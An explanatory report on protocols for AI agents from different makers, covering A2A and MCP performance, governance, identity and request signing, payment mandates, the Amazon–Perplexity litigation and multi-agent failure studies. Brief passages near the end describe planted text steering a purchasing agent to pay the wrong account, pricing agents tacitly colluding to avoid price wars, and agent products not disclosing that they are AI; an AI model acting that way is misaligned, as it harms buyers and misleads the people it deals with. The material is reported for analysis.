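*The Cost of a Hop* (Sinha, Das et al., 2026) compared A2A with NLIP, the protocol that Ecma standardised. Passing a short message between agents took 7 to 8 milliseconds with NLIP on three computers. With the official A2A toolkit, it took 66 to 69 milliseconds on two of them and 32 on the third. Another A2A toolkit took about half as long as the official one on the first two computers. Much of the gap therefore came from the software and not the protocol. On one computer, the total time including the language model's work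 was 778 milliseconds with NLIP and 859 with the official A2A toolkit. The test used a toolkit from before A2A's version 1.0.

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of designs, comparing A2A, IBM's ACP, ANP and Agora with the same models, instructions and tasks. In a test with 1,000 requests, the average response took 9.7 seconds with A2A or ACP, 11.4 with ANP and 13.1 with Agora. On harder questions that required teamwork, A2A's average success score was 9.29 and ACP's was 5.25. It is hard to attribute this gap to the protocols, because both send similar messages over the web and were equally fast in the other test. Differences in how the researchers connected each protocol seem at least as likely to explain it.

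### What bridges can and cannot fix

A bridge is a program that translates messages from one protocol into another. Connecting every pair among 20 agents could require 190 separate integrations. Bridges avoid most of these, because four protocols need at most six bridges, however many agents use them. Bridges can also be fast. Du and colleagues measured an average delay of 0.8 milliseconds per message, although they used a single computer and a stand-in for the agent.

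Many differences between protocols would matter little if good bridges existed. A bridge can rename fields, convert between web formats and turn an ANP description into an A2A card. Disputes about these details are mostly about whose convention other people should adopt. Other differences are technical, and a bridge can't simply translate them away:

- **Tracking work:** a basic MCP tool has no equivalent of an A2A task that pauses for a question. The bridge would have to store the task itself and match the answer to it, whereas the bridges in *ProtocolBench* keep no record between messages.
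- **Encryption:** a bridge has to read a message to translate it, which breaks encryption between the two agents. Du and colleagues warn that ANP's security guarantees don't automatically carry over into an A2A or ACP connection.
- **Fixed or negotiated formats:** a programmer can write a bridge only for formats that are known in advance. Two Agora agents may have agreed on theirs that morning, so a bridge would need a model that could read the protocol document and write its own translation.
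- **Missing information:** a bridge can rename the fields of a quote, but it can't add a tax treatment that the supplier left out.

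## Who sets the standards, and should they be settled now?

Bridges can't supply missing information, so somebody has to decide what a quote must contain. No single body has that job. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts A2A, a committee of eight companies decides what goes into the A2A specification, and each software maker chooses whether to support it. Public agencies have so far mostly offered advice and encouragement.

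### How the Agentic AI Foundation makes decisions

The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reported 146 member organisations in February 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 on 22 October. Members' fees determine how much say they have. The fees below apply to companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and other companies pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

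| Tier | Dues | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate candidates for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Can join working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and public bodies) | Free | No vote and no board seat |

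The Agentic AI Foundation's board appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each of the eight Platinum members. Under the foundation's *project proposals* rules, a new project needs votes from more than half of all committee members (five of the eight) and then the board's approval. The eight Platinum companies therefore hold every vote on the committee and have guaranteed seats on the board.

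The other members give their views mainly through seven working groups, on subjects such as agentic commerce, identity and trust, and traceability. Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, says the groups make proposals to the board and the Technical Committee. For example, a laptop supplier with 300 employees and no Linux Foundation membership could join for $20,000 and argue in the commerce group that every quote should state its tax treatment, but it would have no vote on whether the foundation acted on the idea.

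### Who can change A2A

The foundation decides whether to host a protocol, but a project's own committee usually decides what the protocol contains. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, in the version from before the move to the foundation, gives technical decisions to a steering committee with one seat each for Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research. Anyone can contribute code or text without paying.

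The committee aims for consensus. If it has to vote, each company has one vote, at least half the members must be present, and a majority of those present decides most questions. If only four of the eight companies attend, three could change a specification that more than 150 organisations support. In an electronic vote, five would have to agree. Three companies are unlikely to try this often, because the other five could reverse the change at the next meeting.

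All eight companies sell software or computing services to businesses. None holds its seat as a buyer of laptops or on behalf of the people whose money agents spend. Under the charter, this line-up is for a start-up phase, and the committee must choose a permanent arrangement, which takes effect 18 months after the project began unless the committee picks another date. If the project began when Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation on 23 June 2025, the default date is in late December 2026.

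Extensions follow a slower path. A2A Protocol's *extension and binding governance* requires an experimental extension to have at least one production-quality implementation, adequate documentation, committed maintainers and evidence of "community adoption or interest" before the steering committee votes on making it official. The laptop dealers could take this route with their extension for currency and tax, or leave it unofficial and use it among themselves. Accepting "interest" as evidence sets a low bar, since an extension could pass without any company relying on it.

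### NIST and the formal standards bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme on agents on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives it three aims:

1. Help industry to develop standards for agents, and promote US leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Support open-source protocols that communities develop and maintain.
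3. Advance research on the security and identity of agents.

NIST began by inviting comments on agent security, due by 9 March, and on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation, due by 2 April. It planned listening sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. It also promised research and guidelines, but the initiative leaves industry to write the technical standards.

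In October the foundation listed NIST among its new Associate Members, which can take part in its work but cannot vote. Their goals differ somewhat. NIST wants to cement US dominance in the technology, whereas the foundation's paying members include the Chinese companies Huawei and Ant Group. A German company that buys laptops from a Chinese supplier needs a protocol that firms in both countries will use.

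The word "standard" covers documents at very different stages. The table shows where several projects stood in late 2026.

| Project | Status | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| NLIP (ECMA-430) | Published standard from a formal body | Ecma International |
| A2A 1.0.1 | Stable specification from an industry project | A2A's steering committee |
| A2A 1.1 | Release candidate, close to final | A2A's steering committee |
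| Personal Agent Protocol 0.1 | Draft | Meta and Sierra |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Government programme, not a specification | NIST |

*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) gives the status of the two A2A versions. New protocols are evidently still arriving. The Personal Agent Protocol, which governs how a personal agent identifies itself to a website and gets permission to act, appeared only in October, according to *跨系統AI時代來臨 科技巨頭力推A2UI與PAP開放標準* (葉, 2026).

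Formal bodies use labels that are just as easy to misread. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews or replaces it, and it becomes a standard only if the IETF approves it as one. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) lets community groups publish reports that its members have not endorsed as standards. Engineers began submitting drafts on agent protocols to the IETF in 2025, and a W3C community group on the subject opened the same year. Submitting the drafts and opening the group did not create a standard.

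The European bodies CEN and CENELEC use national votes, as ISO and IEC do, and their standards can carry legal weight. If the European Commission formally cites one of these standards under the AI Act, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. China separates mandatory national standards, marked GB, from recommended ones, marked GB/T. A supplier that claims to follow "the Chinese standard" or "the IETF standard" for agents should therefore be able to give the document's number and status.

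### The Interoperable Context group

OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the software company Notion have formed a separate group. Their open letter, Interoperable Context (2026, last updated 7 December), concerns what customers can take with them when they change agents. "Context" here means the information that makes an agent useful to a customer, such as the customer's documents, instructions and preferences.

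The four companies commit to expanding support for standards that let different agents use the same context. They promise to adopt and extend existing standards, and to develop new ones together where none exist. They have not published a specification of their own, and they invite other companies to join a working group.

Portable context addresses a different problem from A2A. If the company in the laptop example replaced its purchasing agent with a competing one, portable context would let the new agent use the existing list of approved laptops and purchasing instructions, but would not help it ask a supplier for a quote. The aims overlap in one respect, because the letter also covers documents that one agent creates and another can use.

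The letter names MCP, AGENTS.md, Agent Skills and Agent Plugins as work to build on. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts at least the first three, and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) lists OpenAI and Microsoft among the foundation's main backers. But the letter mentions neither the foundation nor A2A, and Google and Anthropic, which launched A2A and MCP respectively, are not among the four companies. The group could send its work to the foundation or compete with it.

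As an exception to its promises, the letter accepts that users and platforms may reasonably expect conversation histories, memories and personalisation to stay private within one agent or platform. There are good privacy reasons for this, but memory also makes an agent hard to replace after a year of use. If a company's old purchasing agent has learned that one supplier always delivers late, and the company cannot export that memory, the new agent will have to learn it again.

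### Why companies give protocols away

Google has a commercial reason to want A2A to spread, since Google Cloud sells services for building and running A2A agents. Rao Surapaneni, a Google Cloud vice-president, told Axios that Google developed A2A expecting customers to use agents from several providers. If those agents can work together, a customer can add Google's without discarding the ones it already has.

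A shared protocol tends to help challengers and firms that sell to everyone. It is less attractive to a company whose customers would find it hard to leave. This could explain why competitors cooperate on the messages between agents, where each wants access to the others' customers, but not on memory. This explanation is an inference from the companies' interests, and they may also support a protocol because their customers ask for it.

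The Agentic AI Foundation argues that more than 150 organisations, some of them direct competitors, would not stay together if one of them controlled the A2A protocol. Google gave up sole control, and IBM, which dropped its own protocol in favour of A2A, has a seat on the committee. Shared control protects large vendors from one another, but it gives a small supplier much less protection if those vendors agree on something that suits them all.

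### How many agents actually use A2A?

Most of the published figures count something other than use.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations supporting A2A, April and August 2026 | Over 150 | Endorsement |
| Organisations contributing to A2A | 262 | Development activity |
| Public MCP servers | Over 10,000 | Tools on offer |
| AI Agent Index products supporting MCP, end of 2025 | 20 of 30 | A product feature |
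| AI Agent Index products supporting A2A, end of 2025 | 6 of 30 | A product feature |
| "AI firms" using A2A, November 2026 | 5 of 22 | Unclear |

Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that the number of supporters had tripled in a year from about 50, but did not define support. The Agentic AI Foundation's count of contributing organisations is higher than the count of supporters. This is possible because correcting a page of documentation also counts as a contribution.

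The same project dashboard shows 6,198 GitHub stars for A2A, down 70 per cent on the previous year. Users star projects that interest them. The Linux Foundation had reported more than 22,000 stars in April, so the dashboard probably counts only new ones. Interest in A2A may have fallen, but stars don't show whether companies are still using it.

The figures from Staufer and colleagues are more informative because they cover products people can use. At the end of 2025, more than three times as many of these products supported MCP as supported A2A. This fits the protocols' purposes, since almost any agent needs tools but only some need to deal with other companies' agents. The figures predate A2A's first stable version and may leave out products whose makers did not advertise support.

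The figure of 5 in 22 comes from a picture caption in Rijo's article. At 23 per cent, it is close to the Index's 20 per cent, but the caption does not identify the firms or who counted them, so the figure adds little until somebody can check the list.

Huawei offers the most concrete example of production use. The foundation reports that Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, to the agents inside HarmonyOS apps. Celia can hand a long task to an app's agent, control the app's screen through that agent, or ask it for recommendations. Tencent's WeChat uses A2A with the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so users can start a message or a call through the assistant.

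Like the laptop order, the WeChat case crosses company boundaries. But a phone maker can tell app developers which protocol to use, while a laptop buyer usually can't dictate what software its suppliers use. The account also comes from A2A's host and doesn't include the number of tasks or users.

In advertising, where agents represent buyers and sellers, take-up is more mixed. Rijo reports that the reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards group, mainly use MCP, with A2A for conversational queries. The large cloud providers' support for A2A shows only that customers can run A2A agents on their platforms.

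A better measure would be the number of tasks that agents from unrelated companies complete together each month. Even a rough figure for supply chains would be stronger evidence about the laptop order than another hundred supporters.

### The argument over timing

The case for agreeing on standards early is partly about who controls them. Surtani (2026), in *Catch Them Early*, argues that neutral governance is easy to set up when a project is young and hard to add later. Surtani is the foundation's chief technology officer, so the argument supports his own organisation's expansion. His example is the merger of OpenTracing and OpenCensus, two overlapping projects for following requests through software. He blames the difficulty of the merger on governance rather than technology.

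A2A's history fits this reasonably well. IBM's protocol merged into A2A about two months after Google gave up sole control of it. But both protocols were only a few months old and had few users who could be disrupted, so the merger might have gone smoothly under any governance.

The foundation has since added a Sandbox stage for young projects. A project can enter with a working implementation, an active maintainer, and either some outside interest or a credible case that people need it. It then has twelve months to apply for the next stage, Growth. Growth requires production use by two unaffiliated organisations and contributions from at least two over six months. If a project misses the deadline, the Technical Committee discusses archiving it. Surtani says people should hold the foundation to account if it has archived nothing after two years.

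This is an argument for deciding early who may change a protocol, and the protocol can still change often. Surtani's own comparison with cloud software supports leaving the technical details open. When the foundation for cloud software started in 2015, its first project, Kubernetes, drew on a decade of experience with Google's internal system, Borg, whereas he estimates that agentic AI is about two years old.

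#### Integration costs

Early agreement saves money only if the agreed protocol stays fairly stable. Twenty agents that all trade with one another would need 190 custom integrations, or 20 adapters for a shared protocol. If each developer wrote an adapter for an early version of A2A and then rewrote it twice, that would be 60 pieces of work, less than a third of 190. One buyer with four suppliers would need 15 pieces of work on the same basis, compared with four custom integrations. Custom code needs maintenance too, so this comparison overstates the extra work of adopting early, but a firm with few partners had little to lose by waiting for version 1.0.

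Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025. The first tagged version followed on 19 May, and version 1.0 was frozen eleven months after the announcement. The web's HTTP/2 protocol took longer: Google announced its forerunner, SPDY, in 2009 and tested it in its own browser and on its own sites before the IETF published HTTP/2 in 2015. The comparison is loose because A2A 1.0 is a stable release and not a formal standard, but A2A 1.0 lacked the years of real traffic that HTTP/2 had behind it.

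#### Safety features

The history of email is a good argument for building in security early. The 1982 specification for sending email had no way to check that a message came from the address it gave. Engineers began standardising such checks in the 2000s, but these protect people only when both the sender's and recipient's systems use them, and forged email is still common.

A2A's maintainers moved much faster, adding signed Agent Cards in version 1.0, less than a year after the protocol's launch. Signing is still optional, so its use could be patchy, as with email. MCP's maintainers also had to repair its security after release. Nalley explains that MCP clients and servers often connect without registering with each other first, which created authorisation problems that the maintainers were still addressing in February 2026. Publishing the protocols early gave their maintainers a chance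 to add protections missing from the first versions before most companies had come to depend on the old designs.

#### Poor designs that stick

Early choices in a standard can last for decades. The 1981 specification of the Internet Protocol allowed about 4.3 billion addresses, which must have seemed enough at the time. In 1995 engineers published a successor that allows far more, and networks are still moving to it.

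A2A has not yet frozen in this way. Version 1.0 broke older programs, which was tolerable because few products used A2A. The same break would be much more disruptive if thousands of suppliers had connected their ordering systems. Low adoption is therefore a reason to correct known faults soon, for example by adding a reliable way to recognise a duplicate order.

#### Rules that suit their authors

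A2A's core gives a client no operation to reject or dispute a result, which is more of a problem for buyers than for sellers. A desire to keep the protocol small explains this gap as well as vendor influence on the committee does, and nothing in the public record shows that a vendor blocked such an operation. Still, a committee with two or three large buyers would probably have discussed the matter sooner. The coming change in the committee's composition is a chance to add buyers, which would take much less work than redesigning the protocol later.

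#### Rules that come before the need

FIPA is the closest precedent for standardising too soon. It issued its first call for proposals in 1996, when few companies had agents to connect, and its 2002 standard kept definitions that no outsider could test. A2A leaves most questions of meaning to extensions, which avoids that mistake. The Agentic AI Foundation adds a practical reason: putting every trade's rules into the core would make A2A harder to implement and slower to change. The drawback is that three suppliers can still use COMPLETED to mean three different things.

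When to settle a rule therefore depends on how much people already know about the need for it. Every laptop quote has a currency and a tax treatment, and businesses have long experience of both, so the dealers could require those fields now. They know much less about how orders between agents go wrong, so a rule for refunds could start as an optional extension with an expiry date, and the dealers could rewrite it after the first few hundred disputes.

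## How can an agent prove who it is and whom it acts for?

A rule about what a quote must contain helps a buyer only if the buyer can tell where the quote came from. Similarly, when the supplier receives an order for 40 laptops, it has to decide whether the sender can commit a company to paying 48,000 euros. That decision involves four questions, and answering one rarely answers the others.

| Question | In the laptop order | Possible evidence |
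|---|---|---|
| Which software is calling? | The purchasing agent's model, harness and version | The developer's signature on the code |
| Who runs it? | The company, or a platform that hosts the agent | A signature on the request |
| Who is its principal? | The company that will owe the money | A statement signed by the company |
| What may it do? | Buy laptops for up to 50,000 euros in total | A limited access token or a payment mandate |

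If a platform runs purchasing agents for 500 companies and signs all their requests with one key, a supplier can tell that a request came from the platform but not which company will pay.

The certificate behind an encrypted web connection ties a key to a domain name, but as *InterSAGE* points out, it does not show who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised it. *InterSAGE* proposes an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. An intruder on the operator's servers could not then pass off different code as the developer's. The proposal is a design without performance tests. A signature on the code would also probably not cover a model that the agent reaches over the internet, so the card could stay valid even if the provider replaced the model.

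### Signing a web request

HTTP Message Signatures, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9421 in 2024, is a standard way to sign a web request. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and gives out the public key, which checks them. The purchasing agent's order would then carry three extra lines:

```http
Content-Digest: sha-256=:HASH-OF-THE-ORDER:
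Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri" "authorization" "content-digest");created=1796638500;expires=1796638560;nonce="k7Qx2";keyid="buyer-key-1"
Signature: sig1=:SIGNATURE:
```

The exchange works like this:

1. The harness calculates a hash of the order, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and puts it in "Content-Digest".
2. In "Signature-Input" it lists what it will sign: the type of request, the address, the access token and the hash. It adds the time, an expiry one minute later, a random value for use only once, and the name of the key.
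3. It writes all of this out in a fixed form and signs the result with the private key. The model never needs to see the key.
4. The supplier's server finds the public key, rebuilds the same text from the request it received, and checks the signature.
5. The server recalculates the hash from the order. It rejects the request if the hash differs, the minute has passed or the random value has appeared before.

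RFC 9421 leaves the two sides to decide how the supplier gets the right public key. The company could register its key when it opens an account. OpenAI publishes the key for its ChatGPT Agent, so any website can check that a request came from that product.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the request and that the signed parts have not changed since. If somebody changed 40 laptops to 400 in transit, the hash would no longer match. The random value stops an eavesdropper from sending a copy of the order, but it does not prevent a duplicate order after the lost connection. If the purchasing agent sends the order again, the harness signs it with a new random value, so both orders have valid signatures.

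A signature also doesn't show that the agent will behave well. It would be just as valid if the agent itself had misread its instructions and ordered 400 laptops, or if a thief had copied the key and signed the order.

### Signing an Agent Card

A2A applies the same idea to the Agent Card. Two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing or field order, so the supplier first puts the card into a standard form. It signs that text and adds the signature and the key's name to the card in a field called "signatures". The purchasing agent removes this field, recreates the standard form and checks the signature.

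The check is only as reliable as the source of the public key. If the agent fetches the card and the key from the same domain over an encrypted connection, the signature adds little, because anyone who controlled the domain could replace both. The signature is more useful when the card comes from a third party's catalogue and the company already has the supplier's key.

Even a valid signature on an agent's card proves only who published the card. *InterSAGE* proposes that the distributor of each skill sign a credential naming the agent that has the skill, so that another agent could not copy the claim. A laptop manufacturer could similarly certify that the supplier is an authorised dealer. A buyer could check this, but it wouldn't show that the supplier delivers on time. The card's signature also doesn't cover later messages, so a buyer who wants proof of the price needs a signed quote.

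### Tokens and the 50,000-euro limit

The token in the A2A example is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that such tokens do not prove who is calling, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The usual precautions are to make a token expire soon, limit it to one service and tie it to a private key, which a thief would also need.

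OAuth 2.0, the most common system for issuing tokens, also lets a token carry scopes, which are labels for what its holder may do. A scope called "create orders" would let the purchasing agent order 40 laptops or 4,000. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions, such as one order for 40 laptops costing no more than 48,000 euros.

If the token included the company's 50,000-euro limit in a form the supplier could read, the supplier would know how much more it could charge. To keep the limit private, the company can check the price against it in its own systems and then authorise only the agreed order. The supplier then gets proof that the agent may spend 48,000 euros, without learning the limit.

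A manager could approve that authorisation, but people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares an agent that keeps asking for permission to an attack in which criminals send login requests until the victim accepts one. A manager is likely to pay more attention to one request to approve the final order than to thirty requests about searches and price lists.

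Authority should also shrink when one agent passes it to another. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a second agent to book the delivery slot, and that agent uses a third to check the office calendar. If *A*₀, *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the sets of actions that the three may take, each set should contain the next, so *A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂. The second agent can book a slot but cannot order laptops, and the third can only read the calendar. *InterSAGE* writes these limits into signed credentials so that a mistake in a later policy setting cannot widen them. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry similar limits along a chain of people and agents.

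For spending limits, the company also needs something like the conservation law in *Agent Contracts*, because several limits can each fit within the budget but together exceed it. Cancellation also has to pass down the chain. If the company withdraws the purchasing agent's authority at noon, the delivery agent should lose its own at the same time. *InterSAGE* lists the lack of such a mechanism among the causes of abuse.

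### Signed mandates for payment

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, deals with payment. Its central document is the mandate, a signed record of what a buyer has authorised. The original version had three kinds:

- **Intent mandate:** what the agent may buy when the buyer is not present, with conditions such as a maximum price.
- **Cart mandate:** the exact goods and total price. The seller signs the cart first, which commits it to those terms, and then the buyer signs.
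- **Payment mandate:** a record for the bank or card network that an agent took part, and whether the buyer was present.

A cart mandate could catch the value added tax mistake. If the cart has to show the final amount, the total will be 57,600 euros, and the harness can refuse to sign. If the seller could read an intent mandate with a maximum of 50,000 euros, it would learn the company's limit, so the company would do better to negotiate first and sign only the cart.

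In a dispute, the signed cart shows which laptops the supplier offered, at what price, and that the holder of the company's key accepted. This comes close to the public commitments that critics of FIPA wanted, at least for payment. The cart doesn't show that the agent chose the right laptops, or that the manager read the cart before approving it.

### Identifiers without a central issuer

So far, the supplier has had to know the company's key beforehand. A decentralised identifier (DID) is meant for parties that have not already exchanged keys. It is an address that leads to a public document containing its owner's public keys. An agent proves that it controls the identifier by signing data with the matching private key. Nobody has to approve the identifier first.

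A fraudster can therefore also create an identifier in seconds. The identifier becomes useful when someone the supplier trusts makes a signed statement about it, called a verifiable credential. For example, a chamber of commerce could certify that the identifier belongs to a registered company, and a bank could certify that the company has credit.

Xu points out that identifiers and credentials do not determine who may register an agent or which directories may list it. Xu's OpenAgenet project, from a Chinese research academy, gives those decisions to a governed authority. A service called Root checks each identity and issues credentials to the directories. To list agents, a directory needs a valid credential and active status in a separate governance record. It may list agents only in its approved fields, so one approved for manufacturing cannot automatically list medical agents.

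So although the identifiers are decentralised, the decision to admit an agent is centralised, at least within one network. A German buyer and a Chinese supplier would need to trust the same authority, or two authorities that recognise each other. OpenAgenet leaves links between separately governed networks to later profiles.

### NIST's concept paper and what followed

On 5 February 2026, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), came from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, which builds reference designs from commercially available technology. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a talk given on 10 November.

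The centre has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI") is open to further comments with no fixed deadline. The centre has yet to publish a draft project description, so companies do not have a NIST design to copy.

NIST's direction is clearest in its blog post, which draws on the comments. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. If the purchasing agent logs in with an employee's password, the supplier's records will show that the employee placed the order, and it will be hard to tell later which of them did. NIST thinks companies can handle many cases with existing standards such as OAuth. Consumer services are harder, because a shop has little control over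 its visitors' agents and may not be able to tell them from people.

### Does an agent have to declare itself?

Many agents are not easy to identify. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index published both a stable name for their web requests and the internet addresses those requests come from. A website needs both to identify an agent, since any program can copy a name. Six products used names like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, the team found no documentation that the product tells users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI.

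An agent that runs in the user's own browser connects from the user's home IP address, so a home address is not always a disguise. The counts describe products at the end of 2025, and some of those products may have changed since. But in September 2026 Amazon made the same complaint about a new product, Meta's assistant Muse.

Amazon's longer dispute is with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's account, browse products and start a purchase. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Amazon could cite a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that collected Facebook users' data with their permission. The court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access despite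 the users' consent.

Amazon says an outside application that buys things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon compares this to how food delivery apps deal with the restaurants whose meals they sell. Amazon also objects that Muse appears to store customers' credentials and that agents bypass its personalised pages. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use stored passwords without seeing them. Even if that is right, the shop would still see what looks like the customer logging in.

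Perplexity argues that its assistant acts for the user and needs no separate permission. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) summarises the company's argument that an agent sent to shop at Amazon does the same thing as a person visiting with a browser. Perplexity also accuses Amazon of trying to protect its own AI tools and show people more advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla were among the groups that supported Perplexity's appeal (EFF, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026).

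The courts have gone back and forth:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Amazon sues |
| March 2026 | A district court bars Comet's assistant from customers' Amazon accounts |
| 4 August 2026 | The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifts the ban |
| 10 September 2026 | The Ninth Circuit leaves its ruling in place |
| 21 September 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint that leans on contract law |

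The appeals court answered a narrow question about who "accesses" Amazon's computers. On the facts before it, the court found that the user did, so Perplexity probably had not broken the hacking law. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent.

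The court expressly declined to create general rules for agents, and a footnote preserved Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. Amazon has now amended its complaint to rely on those terms and to accuse Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case then continued in the district court. The August ruling did not decide whether an agent must identify itself.

The ruling would give the company ordering laptops only limited protection. If the company had accepted terms on the supplier's website that banned agents, sending one might be a breach of contract even if it was not hacking. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, adds that a software provider could still become the responsible party if it did enough to help its users' agents. A court might therefore treat an agent that runs on its provider's servers differently from one in the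 user's browser.

A shop has good reasons to want to know that a visitor is an agent, for instance to limit the number of requests or contact its operator when something goes wrong. But a shop that can identify agents can also block every agent except its own. An agent's maker has a reason not to disclose that it is an agent as long as disclosure is likely to get it blocked.

### Letting websites state their rules

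Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a middle course between admitting every agent and blocking them all. A website would publish a file, "agent-permissions.json", with rules for what agents may do on its pages. The laptop supplier might include this one:

```json
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#place-order",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
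}
```

A rule in the file can allow an agent to click the "place order" button only after a person approves. Other rules can limit how often an agent acts, such as ten posts an hour, or give instructions in ordinary language. The file can also direct agents to an A2A or MCP address, so the purchasing agent could contact the supplier's agent instead of filling in web forms.

The new file is modelled on robots.txt, which websites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. Robots.txt covers only the collection of pages, whereas the new file covers clicks and forms. Neither file can force anyone to comply. Marro and colleagues expect many makers of agents to follow the rules if they get the chance, as the large search engines do, and suggest that websites concentrate on blocking the rest.

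They accept that the scheme will not suit websites that depend on human attention, such as those funded by advertising. These may include Amazon, if Perplexity is right about Amazon's motives. A laptop supplier earns its money from sales, so it has more to gain from letting agents in.

### An ID for each agent

Alan Chan, one of the proposal's contributors, had earlier described a broader scheme with other colleagues in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running instance of an AI system, such as one conversation with a chatbot, would have its own ID, much as each aircraft has its own registration. People dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up details such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and his co-authors thought IDs were most justified for systems that can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

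IDs could also help companies track people. If the purchasing agent used the same ID everywhere, suppliers could share records and discover what the company had paid before. Giving each instance of the agent a new ID reduces this risk, provided the operator keeps a private record of who used which ID and discloses it only when there is good reason. But a new ID has no history, so a company that wants credit for 299 orders paid on time has to let the supplier connect those orders.

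IDs could also help powerful websites exclude rivals. This is a realistic concern, as Amazon blocked Muse even without an ID scheme. Websites that cannot tell agents apart may block all of them, so IDs could help well-behaved agents gain access, but only to websites that want them. No ID format can stop a dominant shop from refusing a competitor's agent, so preventing that is a matter for competition law.

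The burden on small developers depends on what an ID requires. Creating a key pair costs almost nothing, and a hosting platform could issue IDs for all the agents it runs. Safety certification is much more expensive, and if suppliers demanded it for every purchase, small firms might have to rent their agents from large ones. Limiting the demand to high-risk uses would help, and so would accepting other kinds of assurance, such as advance payment. A supplier that receives 48,000 euros before it ships has much less need to know which software placed the order.

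## What goes wrong when agents from different makers work together?

Suppose the supplier has checked the purchasing agent's signature and knows which company will pay. The order can still go wrong in three ways:

- **Misunderstanding:** the supplier's agent reports the laptops as "delivered" when a courier collects them, and the purchasing agent pays as if they had arrived. Both agents are honest.
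- **Attack:** somebody poses as the supplier, or plants text that leads the purchasing agent to send the money to the wrong account.
- **Harmful joint behaviour:** three suppliers' pricing agents each learn that cutting prices starts a price war, so all three stop doing it. Every agent works as its owner intended, and the company pays more.

A standard might prevent such a failure or only make it easier to detect. It could also spread the failure by connecting more agents that share a flaw.

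### Misunderstandings between honest agents

Traders dealt with the "delivered" problem long before AI. The International Chamber of Commerce first published its Incoterms, a set of standard trade terms, in 1936. Under the term FCA, the seller has delivered once it hands the goods to the buyer's carrier. Under DAP, it has delivered when the goods reach the agreed place, ready for unloading. If every quote had to include one of these codes, and the harness paid only when the matching event occurred, this misunderstanding would be unlikely.

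Most recorded failures in teams of agents have other causes, though. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records of agents working together and sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings. The first version of the paper covered more than 200 tasks and involved six expert annotators, and a later one covered 1,642 records from seven toolkits for building agent teams.

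| Heading | Share of failures | Common types |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | About 44% | Repeating a finished step (15.7%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the work | About 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

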